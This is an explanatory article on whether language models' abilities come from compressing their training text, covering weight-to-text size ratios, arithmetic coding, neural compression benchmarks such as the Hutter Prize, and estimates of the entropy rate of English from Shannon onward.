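# Compression and language model capability: how much of their training text the weights hold

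## The compression argument and its two readings

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by running the program over trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. The finished weights often take up hundreds or thousands of times less space than the text, and they are all the program keeps of it. Even so, the model can summarize a novel, explain a theorem, imitate a newspaper's style and sometimes repeat a passage word for word. Many researchers describe such a model as a compressed version of its training text, and some attribute its abilities to this compression.

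They disagree about what the small size shows. Human text may contain little information, so that a small file can hold everything of substance in it. Or it may contain a great deal, most of which the model loses, and the model's users are satisfied with an approximation. Much of the disagreement arises because "information" means different things in these two claims.

### Tokens, parameters and bits

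Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. An English token averages four to five characters, and each English letter takes one byte, or eight bits, of storage. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) puts the average at 3.7 bytes per token for Llama 2 and 4.4 for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives 4.35 bytes per token on English and 3.84 on Chinese for a recent Qwen model from China.

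Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the model keeps afterwards. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a Llama model with 70 billion parameters makes a 140-gigabyte (GB) file (Willison, 2023).

A bit is also a unit of surprise. Suppose a model has read "She poured the tea into the" and gives the next word a probability of 1/2 for "cup", 1/4 for "pot", and 1/8 each for "sink" and "saucer". The code length of a word is the number of bits needed to write it down, given those predictions:

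code length = −log₂(probability)

So "cup" takes one bit, "pot" two, and "sink" or "saucer" three. Likelier words get shorter codes. The average code length, weighted by probability, is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of the prediction. A model that gave all four words equal probability would need two bits every time. If the words occur in the stated proportions, no coding method can average less than 1.75 bits. Code lengths add up from token to token, so a whole book has a code length too. The entropy rate of a kind of text is the lowest average code length per token (or per character) that any predictor could reach on it.

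In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments reduce the code length of the training text. In a post that Willison (2024) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, compares the task to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words.

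### The steps of the argument

The argument from compression to ability runs like this:

1. The weights are much smaller than the training text.
2. The model nevertheless recalls a great deal of what the text said.
3. The weights must therefore be a compact representation of the text.
4. That compactness explains the model's ability, including its ability to handle text it has never seen.

*I am, myself, a lossy compression*, by the Princeton researcher Conklin, states almost all of the compression argument. The training data takes up tens of terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and the model takes up gigabytes, yet the model recalls specific facts from specific web pages and answers questions that were not in the data. Conklin attributes both abilities to lossy compression, which permanently discards part of the original, as JPEG does with a photograph.

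Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, explains how compactness could produce ability. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, since a heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter and a bomb produces neutrons faster as their number grows. Hinton argues that the model has to save space because it has perhaps a trillion connections, against a human brain's hundred trillion, but must hold thousands of times more knowledge than a person. Storing the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how heaps and bombs differ, takes less room than storing each separately. On his account, such a model would find many analogies, including some that no person has noticed.

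A model that recalls a lot of its training text doesn't necessarily store it compactly, because what it recalls may be a small share of the total. Sixteen gigabytes, the size of a small model, would hold the plain text of some 16,000 books at a megabyte each without compression. A model could therefore impress its users with how much it recalls while having kept one part in several thousand of what it read. To infer compression from recall, we need to know how much the model recalls in total and how exactly.

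Hinton also offers a rival explanation for the last step. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, he argues that predicting the first word of an answer requires understanding the question. That would be true however many weights the model had. If this is the main explanation, the model's small size may help but isn't the cause. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) suggest one theory of how small size could lead to generalization: a model with no room left to memorize examples one by one has to share information between them.

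### The size ratio

Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, makes a good worked example because Meta published the amount of training data, a little over 15 trillion tokens. At 4.5 bytes a token:

- text: 15 trillion × 4.5 bytes ≈ 67 TB
- weights: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB
- ratio: 67 TB ÷ 16 GB ≈ 4,200

The inputs are too rough to support a ratio more precise than "about 4,000 to one". The weights come to less than 0.01 bits per token of training text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel did the same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model and got 0.07 bits per token.

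Morris and colleagues describe what is evidently the 8-billion model differently, as about 32 GB of weights trained on about 7 TB of text, a ratio of only 220. Their figure for the weights differs because 8 billion parameters occupy 32 GB at 32 bits each. The 7 TB is harder to explain, because it works out at under half a byte per token, far too little for raw text. A strong compressor would reduce the text to roughly that size, so they may have meant compressed text, but they mention the figure in passing and don't derive it. The decimal point could also be off by one place.

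The choice of model is a larger source of variation. Wolfram (2023), in an essay on ChatGPT, counted 175 billion weights in GPT-3 and a few hundred billion words of training text. That is a little under one weight per word, and Wolfram concluded that there was "rather little 'compression'". The last row below assumes 300 billion words at six bytes each.

| Model and basis of the count | Text | Weights | Ratio |
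|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, raw text, 16-bit weights | 67 TB | 16 GB | 4,200 |
| Llama 3 8B, raw text, 32-bit weights | 67 TB | 32 GB | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 8B, figures of Morris and colleagues | 7 TB | 32 GB | 220 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw text, 16-bit weights | 67 TB | 140 GB | 480 |
| GPT-3, counts from Wolfram, 16-bit weights | about 2 TB | 350 GB | about 5 |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another model in the Llama 3 family, with 405 billion parameters. Its ratio would be about 80 for the same amount of text.

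The ratio of training text to weights became hundreds of times larger between GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B because developers chose to train smaller models on much more text, not because human language became simpler. The figure of 4,000 therefore mostly reflects a decision about how to divide training compute between model size and amount of text, and it doesn't measure the information content of English.

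### Little information, or loose standards

Wolfram's explanation of why ChatGPT works is that language is "at a fundamental level somehow simpler than it seems". Grammar rules out most sequences of words. Meaning rules out many more, such as "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", which is grammatical but not something people write. A fairly plain network learned these constraints from examples, and Wolfram takes this as a sign that language has laws, perhaps quite simple ones, that people could one day write out. This is the low-information reading. Zvi Mowshowitz reaches it by a different argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy had called the compression of 15 trillion tokens into billions of parameters dramatic. Mowshowitz asks, "Is it that dramatic?", since most tokens contain little information or nothing new. The 70-billion-parameter model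 has about 0.5% as many parameters as training tokens, which Mowshowitz considers "kind of a lot".

Karpathy holds the approximate-recall reading, describing what a model retains from training as "a hazy recollection" of the internet. A model asked about a particular book will often give a roughly correct answer. Its answers improve a good deal if the prompt includes the chapter, because the model can then draw on the text itself. According to Patel, the model's temporary record of its prompt grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times what the weights have available for each token of training text. *Learning is Forgetting*, the research paper behind Conklin's essay, argues more formally that models retain only the training information relevant to their objective. The popular version of the idea compares the model to a blurry JPEG.

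How much a blurred copy leaves out depends on what counts as a difference. CERT.at (2025), the Austrian computer security team, gives the example of repeatedly asking a model for a limerick about a horse in a bar. The wording changes nearly every time, but the limericks are all the same if only the idea matters.

Simple underlying rules would explain fluent answers on subjects that no training document covered, but not a wrong date in an otherwise sound biography. Blurred recall easily explains the wrong date, but its standard of "good enough" is a problem. Conklin says that the training objective determines what counts as an error, but that objective scores the exact next token, so a faithful paraphrase gets no credit unless the model also gave the original words a high probability. Users therefore accept looser wording than the pretraining objective rewards. If a model loses the exact wording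 of most documents, limited capacity is a more likely reason than an objective that ignores wording.

### Three meanings of "effective information content"

Wolfram asks what the "effective information content" of human language is. The phrase can mean at least three quantities:

- **Exact information:** the bits needed to reproduce the text exactly, which is its code length under the best available predictor.
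- **Structural information:** the bits needed to describe the text's regularities, meaning the patterns that also hold in other text of the same kind.
- **Information within a tolerance:** the bits needed to produce a version that differs from the original by no more than an agreed amount. The measure of that difference is the distortion.

We can calculate them for a toy language from Wolfram's essay, whose texts consist only of balanced opening and closing parentheses. That rule fits in a sentence, so the structural information is tiny. But about 2⁹⁸⁶ texts of 1,000 symbols obey it, so picking out one of them takes about 986 bits, nearly a full bit per symbol. If the reader will accept a copy with one symbol in ten wrong, a little over 500 bits is enough. If any balanced text of the right length is acceptable, the reader needs only the rule and about ten bits to specify the length. The answer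 within a tolerance can therefore lie almost anywhere between the other two.

Wolfram also trained a small network, with about 400,000 weights, on this language. After some ten million examples, it still gave a 15% probability to a closing parenthesis where none could legally go. The rule fits in one sentence, but the network had not fully learned it. A network can therefore be far larger than the structural information in its training text. Wolfram expects the same of ChatGPT, and thinks its weights are "very likely far from" the shortest possible description of what it learned.

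Ordinary text mixes regularity with detail. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and prints the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply doesn't need to store those digits, but to a model that can't, they are arbitrary and take about 100 bits to store. A page of stock prices, by contrast, contains a lot of exact information and almost no structure. Karpathy says that a random document from a training set is often junk of this sort, such as ticker symbols, and that most of the compression a large model performs is "memory work instead of cognitive work".

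The two readings differ over which of these quantities is small. Exact information is much larger than the weights. Even if Morris and colleagues' 7 TB is the size of the coded text, it is more than 400 times the 16 GB of an 8-billion-parameter model. The low-information reading can therefore be right only as a claim about structure, which is how Wolfram means it. Mowshowitz's remark about tokens is closer to a claim about exact information, and read that way it accounts for a factor of about ten out of the 4,000. On the approximate-recall reading, exact information is large, but little remains once people tolerate errors. Both readings could be right. The difference between them is whether the weights hold mainly rules or also a very large number of details, stored approximately.

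## How a predictive model becomes a lossless compressor

A language model outputs only probabilities for the next token, so it can't compress a file by itself. A short program called an arithmetic coder uses those probabilities to encode the text as a compressed file, whose size is approximately the text's code length under the model. The compression is lossless, meaning that anyone with the compressed file and the same model can recover the original text exactly.

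### Arithmetic coding, step by step

The coder represents a whole text as a single small interval between 0 and 1. For example, with a toy model that has a vocabulary of a few words, the coder would represent the text "The cat sat" as one such interval.

1. Before any text, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "There" 0.3 and "We" 0.2. The coder divides the line from 0 to 1 among them in alphabetical order, with each share as wide as the token's probability. It keeps the share of "The", from 0 to 0.5.
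2. After "The", the model gives "bird" 0.4, "cat" 0.25 and "dog" 0.35. The coder divides the stretch from 0 to 0.5 in those proportions and keeps the share of "cat", from 0.2 to 0.325.
3. After "The cat", the model gives "sat" 0.8 and "slept" 0.2. The coder keeps the share of "sat", from 0.2 to 0.3.

The final interval is 0.1 wide, which is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, the probability of the whole text under the model. To write it in bits, the coder halves the line again and again. A 0 selects the lower half of what remains and a 1 selects the upper half, until the selected piece lies entirely inside the final interval:

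| Bits so far | Selected piece | Inside 0.2 to 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5 | no |
| 01 | 0.25 to 0.5 | no |
| 010 | 0.25 to 0.375 | no |
| 0100 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | no |
| 01000 | 0.25 to 0.28125 | yes |

The compressed file is 01000. As plain text, "The cat sat" takes 88 bits.

The code length of the text is −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits. The coder used five because it can only write whole bits and the selected piece has to fit inside the interval. It never needs more than the code length rounded up, plus one bit. This excess of at most two bits occurs once for the whole text, so it is negligible for a novel. A code that gave every token its own string of bits would add far more over a long text, because it would use at least one bit for "sat", whose code length is only 0.32 bits.

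The decoder needs the five bits, the model and the number of tokens. It runs the model on an empty text and gets the same probabilities as the coder. The piece from 0.25 to 0.28125 lies in the share of "The", so "The" is the first token. The decoder then runs the model on "The", finds the piece in the share of "cat", and continues until it has decoded "sat". Its probabilities have to match the coder's exactly. A small difference in rounding could put the piece in a neighbouring share, and every later prediction would be based on the wrong text.

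Training reduces code length, so it also shortens the file that an arithmetic coder would write. For this reason, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way of training language models as a maximum-compression objective.

### Chinchilla on text, pictures and speech

Researchers were already using neural networks to compress text in the 1990s. Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried the idea with large models, using DeepMind's Chinchilla, with up to 70 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2. They also trained small models of the same general design, the Transformer, on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. For comparison, they ran gzip, a common file compressor, and LZMA2, the stronger method in the 7-Zip program.

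Each test set was one gigabyte. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as of March 3, 2006. The images were small greyscale patches from ImageNet, a photograph collection, and the audio came from LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks. The language models could process only short passages, so the researchers split the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each from a fresh start, with the weights fixed. Because Chinchilla accepts only text, they turned each pixel or sound sample into a text character and separately stored the one bit that each conversion lost.

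The table gives compression rates, meaning compressed size as a percentage of original size. The gzip and LZMA2 rates are for whole files, which these programs compress better than short pieces.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
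| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia text to about a quarter of the size that gzip did. Its training data included Wikipedia, so it probably contained much of the test text. Later models do better on text that was not in their training data.

The image and audio results attracted more attention. Delétang and colleagues say in their abstract that Chinchilla compressed ImageNet patches to 43.4% of their original size and LibriSpeech samples to 16.4%, but their results table lists 48.0% and 21.0%. Both differences are 4.6 percentage points, which suggests that the researchers changed how they counted some fixed overhead. On either set of figures, Chinchilla beat the specialized formats PNG (58.5% on images) and FLAC (30.3% on audio), although its developers had trained it on text. It adapted to the images and audio as it read them, and compression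 generally improved over the course of each piece. The small Transformer, which had learned little besides Wikipedia, gave such low probabilities to what came next in an image that its compressed files were more than twice as large as the originals.

### Charging for the weights

These figures all leave out the size of the model. The decoder can't run without the model, so a recipient who doesn't already have Chinchilla needs the weights as well as the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues call the rate without the weights the raw rate. Their adjusted rate includes the weights, at two bytes per parameter. For gzip the two rates are practically the same, since the program takes up only a few kilobytes. For Chinchilla 70B, the weights add 140 GB to the compressed size of one gigabyte of test data, which raises the rate on Wikipedia from 8.3% to 14,008.3%.

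The weights are a one-time cost, however, and the saving grows with the amount of text. For N gigabytes of text, Chinchilla and gzip break even when

140 + 0.083 × N = 0.323 × N

which gives N ≈ 583 GB. If gzip has to work in the same 2,048-byte pieces as the model, its rate rises to 48.1% and the break-even point falls to about 350 GB. Against LZMA2 it is about 950 GB. All three results assume that the rates on Wikipedia hold for other text. The 67 TB that Llama 3 read in training would be more than enough in every case.

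In the main comparison, the Transformer with 3.2 million parameters had the best adjusted rate on Wikipedia, 17.7%. Its weights take up 6.4 megabytes (MB). Each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save. Compressing the weights with ordinary methods hardly changes this. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a model with 38 million parameters, the file was still 92.2% of its original size.

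### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the paper, has run the Hutter Prize, a contest based on this accounting principle, since 2006. Entrants must now compress enwik9, and improving the record by a given percentage earns that percentage of a nominal €500,000. The score is the size of the compression program plus the size of an archive that unpacks itself with no other input. The rules forbid dictionaries, network access and graphics processors, and the program must run in 10 GB of memory within about 50 hours.

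The reason for counting the decompressor is easiest to see in an extreme case from the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, its page of questions and answers. A model could give enwik9 a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. The code length would then be −log₂(1), or zero bits, but the model would have to contain the whole of enwik9. At the other extreme, a model that considered all texts of that length equally likely would need almost no space and would save none. The total,

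size of the model + code length of the text given the model,

is smallest somewhere in between. Without the first term, an entrant could train an enormous network on all of Wikipedia and win by storing the answer.

The table in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the official record as 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with *fx2-cmix*, a program that rearranges the Wikipedia articles and mixes the predictions of many small models. The next winning entry must be below 109,685,197 bytes. Trained weights count toward the total size under these rules. *cmix-obias*, a submission that builds on *fx2-cmix*, includes a correction network trained in advance, whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

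An entrant can also avoid sending the trained weights. The program starts with an untrained network, predicts a stretch of text, encodes it, trains on it and moves on to the next. The decoder recovers each stretch and trains on it in exactly the same way, so it arrives at the same weights. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) used a Transformer that learns this way to compress enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder. The Transformer's 163 million parameters would take up 326 MB at two bytes each, three times the size of the whole package, but the package includes only a small starting network of 4.33 MB. The decoder rebuilds the final weights along with the text, so a model's file can be several times larger than a complete description of the model.

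In *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, Downing (2026) reports that *tufazip* needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about a week, which rules it out for the Hutter Prize. He entered it in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, where Mahoney also counts the decompressor but accepts slow programs that need a lot of memory. It ranked second when he submitted it in September 2026. By November, a dozen programs that combine neural networks with other methods could beat its score.

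### What the code file supplies

A lossless compressor recovers the text exactly however bad its model is, because the code file supplies whatever the model fails to predict. If a model gave each of the 256 possible bytes the same probability every time, the code file would be as long as the original, but the decoder would still make no mistakes. Suppose a biography gives a year of birth. The weights let the model predict that a year comes next, but the model gives a thousand years equal probability. The coder then uses about ten bits to record the year in the code file, and the decoder reads it back correctly.

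At the 8.3% compression rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, the code file for Llama 3 70B's training text would be about 5.6 TB, forty times the size of the weights. Web text may be harder or easier to predict than Wikipedia, and newer models predict better, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for the code file to be as small as the weights.

A good compression rate doesn't show that the weights contain the text. Chinchilla compressed pictures better than PNG did, even though those pictures almost certainly never appeared in its training data. The gzip program is only a few kilobytes, too small to contain Wikipedia, yet it reduces Wikipedia's size by two-thirds.

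Delétang and colleagues also had Chinchilla 70B continue a Wikipedia passage on the House of Lords three times. The prompt was 1,948 bytes long and stopped in the middle of a sentence about a hereditary peer who also holds a life peerage. In the original, such a peer stays in the House without needing an election. The continuations were fluent and on the right subject, but one was about which title the peer may use, another about which title is normal, and the third about sitting as a life peer. If the weights had held the passage word for word, at least one continuation would probably have matched. This is a single passage, and others might have come out differently. The model compressed text of this kind to a twelfth of its size, but here it didn't reproduce the original without a code file.

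Decompression uses the compressed file as well as the weights, while people who use a chatbot have only the weights and whatever they put in the prompt. Recovering a text exactly in a compression experiment is therefore no evidence that the same model could reproduce it from a prompt.

### From compressor back to predictor

A compressor can also be turned into a predictive model, at least in principle. To get predictions out of gzip, Delétang and colleagues appended each possible next byte to a text, compressed the result and noted how much longer the output became. They halved the byte's probability for every additional bit. The method produced gibberish. Its continuations of the House of Lords passage were strings of letters and punctuation with hardly any words.

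One reason is that gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, and then giving common symbols shorter codes. The saving from a pointer depends on a whole string, so a test that adds one byte at a time doesn't measure it.

Compressed files also contain a whole number of bits, so the method can only give two symbols odds of 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and so on. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) consider a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which are odds of 1.5 to 1. The closest choice, 2 to 1, wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

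Mazor and colleagues proved that a better conversion exists for one class of compressors. They call a compressor monotone if it preserves dictionary order: whenever one text comes before another alphabetically, its code comes before the other's code too. Arithmetic coding has this property, because the coder lays out the shares in order along the line. Their theorem, from October 2026, has two halves:

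- Take an efficient next-token predictor whose average code length on some source of texts is within δ bits of the source's entropy. It yields an efficient monotone compressor whose average output is within δ + 2 bits of the entropy.
- Take an efficient monotone compressor whose average output is within δ bits of the entropy. It yields an efficient next-token predictor whose average code length is also within δ bits.

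These margins apply to complete texts, not to each token. The first half follows from arithmetic coding, which accounts for the two extra bits. For the second half, Mazor and colleagues feed random bits to the decompressor. It then produces a text with a k-bit code with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, so short codes correspond to likely texts. All texts that begin with the same words are consecutive in dictionary order, and in a monotone scheme the random inputs that produce them are consecutive too. A quick search finds both ends of this range of inputs, and its width is the probability of the opening words. In the toy example, the range is 0.125 wide for "The cat" and 0.1 wide for "The cat sat". Dividing 0.1 by 0.125 recovers the model's probability of 0.8 for "sat".

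The theorem doesn't count the size of the model or the compressor. It shows that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it into a short file, whether the weights are smaller or larger than the training text. It therefore doesn't support the claim that a model is capable because its weights are compact.

Without the monotone condition, the second half fails if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. With such a function, a program can stretch a short random string, the seed, into a string twice as long that no efficient program can tell from random bits. Suppose each text is the long string followed by its seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, which is the best possible result. A predictor works from left to right, so it has to predict the long string before it sees the seed,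 and it has no efficient way to do that. For long enough texts, it uses more bits than the compressor by at least about the length of the seed.

Mazor and colleagues see the failure to preserve order as an explanation for the poor results with ordinary compressors, and gzip doesn't preserve order. But gzip is also a weaker compressor than a large model. A monotone program that compressed Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size, as gzip does, would guarantee only a predictor with a code length nearly four times Chinchilla's.

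## How many bits English text contains

A perfect predictor would let an arithmetic coder compress English down to its entropy rate. Nobody has such a predictor, so the exact rate is unknown. Researchers have been improving their estimates of it since the mid-twentieth century, first using human predictions and now using language models.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, first estimated the number of bits per character in English from letter frequencies. The 26 letters and the space make 27 symbols, and if all were equally likely, each would take log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits. Accounting for the unequal frequencies of single letters reduces this to 4.03 bits, using pairs of letters reduces it to 3.32, and using groups of three reduces it to about 3.1. Tables for longer groups did not exist, so this method missed most of the effect of grammar and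 meaning.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon drew on a person's knowledge of the language. The subject guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, kept guessing until correct, and then went on to the next letter. One passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The subject needed 15 guesses for the "r" of "reverse" and 17 for the "v", but got the next three letters on the first try. Of the 102 symbols in the passage, the subject guessed 79 on the first try and 8 on the second. Only eight took more than five guesses.

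The list of guess counts is enough to recover the passage. Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who always made the same guesses in the same situation. If the list gives 15 for a letter, the twin's fifteenth guess is that letter. The list therefore contains exactly as much information as the passage, and because it consists mostly of ones, its entropy is easier to estimate. The twin serves the same purpose as the decoder's copy of the model in arithmetic coding.

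Let q₁ be the share of letters guessed at the first attempt, q₂ the share at the second, and so on. The entropy F of the next letter then lies between two bounds:

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

Guess counts give only upper and lower bounds on the uncertainty per letter, because different probabilities can produce the same counts. Suppose a subject gets 80% of letters on the first attempt and the other 20% on the second. If every letter was an 80-to-20 choice between two candidates, the uncertainty would be 0.72 bits per letter, which is the upper bound. If instead 60% of the letters were certain and 40% were an even choice between two candidates, the subject would get half of the even choices on the first attempt, so the counts would again be 80% and 20%. The average uncertainty would then be only 0.4 bits per letter, which is the lower bound.

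The main test used samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With about 100 letters of context, the subject guessed 80 out of 100 letters on the first attempt, and the bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter. By this estimate, a good predictor makes roughly 75% of the bits redundant. He thought the structure of paragraphs and chapters might raise the redundancy further.

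A hundred guesses for each length of context is a small sample. The estimated upper bound rose from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six, even though more context can't make an ideal predictor worse. The proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser. From rough calculations, Shannon judged that the bound was low enough to hold despite human mistakes.

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a person guess the next character of a text. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), by Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, his only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.41 bits per character, with 70 characters of context, and extrapolating to unlimited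 context gave 1.22. They also found that small samples can make the estimate too low, and that each context length may need about a thousand predictions, ten times as many as Shannon used.

### Betting on the next letter

A correct first guess doesn't show how confident the subject was. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King measured that confidence by having people gamble. Before each letter, the subject divided an imaginary capital among the 27 symbols, and the share on the correct symbol was multiplied by 27. Spreading the capital evenly left the total unchanged, and putting half of it on the correct symbol multiplied the total by 13.5.

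The shares are probabilities, so the capital records the subject's code length. For a starting capital of 1 and n letters,

code length per letter = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂(final capital)

At 1.25 bits per letter, one dollar would become about 10⁷⁹ dollars after 75 letters.

In the first experiment, twelve people bet on 75 characters of the same Jefferson biography. Ren and colleagues report individual results of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that combining all the bets into one weighted average gave 1.25, which is better than the best individual result. In the second experiment, two people bet on 220 characters from a psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30.

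Cover and King also warned against speaking of a single entropy of English, because English has many sources and each has its own entropy. Shannon had noticed that people generally predicted newspapers, scientific writing and poetry less accurately than ordinary literary prose.

All these experiments removed capitals, digits and punctuation. Teahan and Cleary found that simplifying text this way improved its compression by about 10%, so comparing a person's result on 27 symbols with a computer's result on full text slightly favors the person. Their own program, which predicted each character from statistics on the few characters before it, reached 1.46 bits per character after training on related books. They doubted that programs of this kind could improve dramatically, because people can use meaning and the programs could not.

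### Why a code length is only an upper bound

Suppose the true probabilities of the next token are p and a model's are q. The model's average code length, also called its cross-entropy, has two parts:

average code length = entropy of p + Σ p × log₂(p/q)

The second part is the number of extra bits due to the model's errors. It is zero for a perfect model and positive otherwise. In the earlier example about pouring tea, it was 0.25 bits for a model that gave all four words equal probability.

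In that example, we could separate the text's entropy from the bits added by the model's errors because the true proportions were given. With real text, we can measure only the total. A code length of 0.6 bits per character might mean that the entropy is 0.6 and the model is perfect, or that the entropy is 0.3 and the model's errors add the other 0.3.

The bound also assumes that the model hasn't stored the test text. Text written before the model was trained can give a figure that is too low, so a valid bound requires text written after training.

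### Ten thousand characters of context

People tire of guessing letters after a few hundred characters, so Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to study how predictability changes over much longer stretches. They used three public models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and trained a fourth with 1.7 billion. They ran all four on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poems.

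On C4, a large collection of web pages, the code length after 100 characters was within the 1951 bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, the three public models gave almost identical results. The code length of Wikipedia text kept falling in a similar way. Poems were harder to predict, and their code length seemed to level off, but Scheibner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to poetry itself or to the models' training data.

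Part of the decline came from tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty, whose share grew as the context got longer. Scheibner and colleagues call this "emergent certainty". One cause may be that long passages repeat many names and phrases. The remaining tokens also became slightly easier to predict, and the two effects contributed about equally. During the training of the 1.7-billion model, the code length came close to its final value early on at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones.

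Developers train models on text like C4, so some passages may have been familiar to the models. But Scheibner and colleagues also found long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred a given distance apart and calculated how much one character reveals about the other. The amounts were tiny, but on C4 they remained measurable over thousands of characters and fell by only about a quarter for each tenfold increase in distance.

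More context may keep helping for at least two reasons. Distant parts of a text may depend on each other directly, as when a story's ending refers to its first scene. Or the whole text may share a topic and style, which the model identifies more precisely with more context. If the second explanation is right, the code length should level off at the uncertainty that remains once the topic and style are known. Since it hasn't levelled off yet, Scheibner and colleagues infer that this remaining uncertainty must be less than half a bit per character.

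### Hilberg's conjecture

The entropy rate might be zero if predictions keep improving as more of the text is known. Wolfgang Hilberg proposed this in 1990 after replotting the results of the guessing game. He thought the uncertainty about the next character fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters already known. A curve of this shape that passes through 1.3 bits at 100 characters gives 0.13 bits at 10,000 and 0.013 at a million. The total information in a text would still grow, but only as the square root of its length, so a text four times as long would contain twice as much.

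Taken literally, the conjecture implies that someone who had read an infinitely long text could predict the next character with certainty. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out that the fit covered only about 100 characters and argues for a weaker version, in which the information that one block of text gives about the next grows as a power of the block length. The entropy rate can then be positive. For example, the uncertainty might be 0.4 + 9/√N bits, which also gives 1.3 at 100 characters but never falls below 0.4.

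The measurements on C4 do not rule out either version. The code length was still falling at 10,000 characters, as both predict, but much more slowly than the 1951 data would suggest under the original conjecture. A model's code length could also level off because the model uses distant context poorly, even if the true entropy kept falling. No finite experiment can determine the limit, and *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* says there was no clear way to verify the law. Most researchers suppose that the entropy rate is positive, according to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023), which constructs mathematical examples of sources where it is zero.

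### A tree model of meaning

None of these measurements explains why English carries about one bit per character. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues propose in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) that the figure is related to how texts divide into units of meaning. For example, a story divides into a few main parts, each part divides into a few scenes, and so on down to single words.

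The code length of 925 stories from the online forum Reddit, measured with Llama 3.3 70B, was 2.56 nats per token. A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits, so this is 3.7 bits per token. At 4.3 bytes per token, a typical figure for English fiction, that is about 0.86 bits per byte.

They then calculated an entropy from a model that contains no words:

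1. Take a text of N tokens and place K − 1 dividers at random among them, which gives at most K chunks.
2. Divide each chunk again in the same way.
3. Stop when a chunk has only one token or the dividers leave it whole.

For K = 4, ten tokens can be divided in 286 ways, so recording which division occurred takes log₂(286), or 8.2, bits. Adding this up for all the divisions in a long text gives about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56.

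Zhong and colleagues had language models divide real stories into coherent chunks, level by level. They chose K = 4 because it best matched the sizes of the chunks, not to make these figures agree. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people, and 6 for modern poetry. The measured code lengths rose in the same order and were close to the calculated ones.

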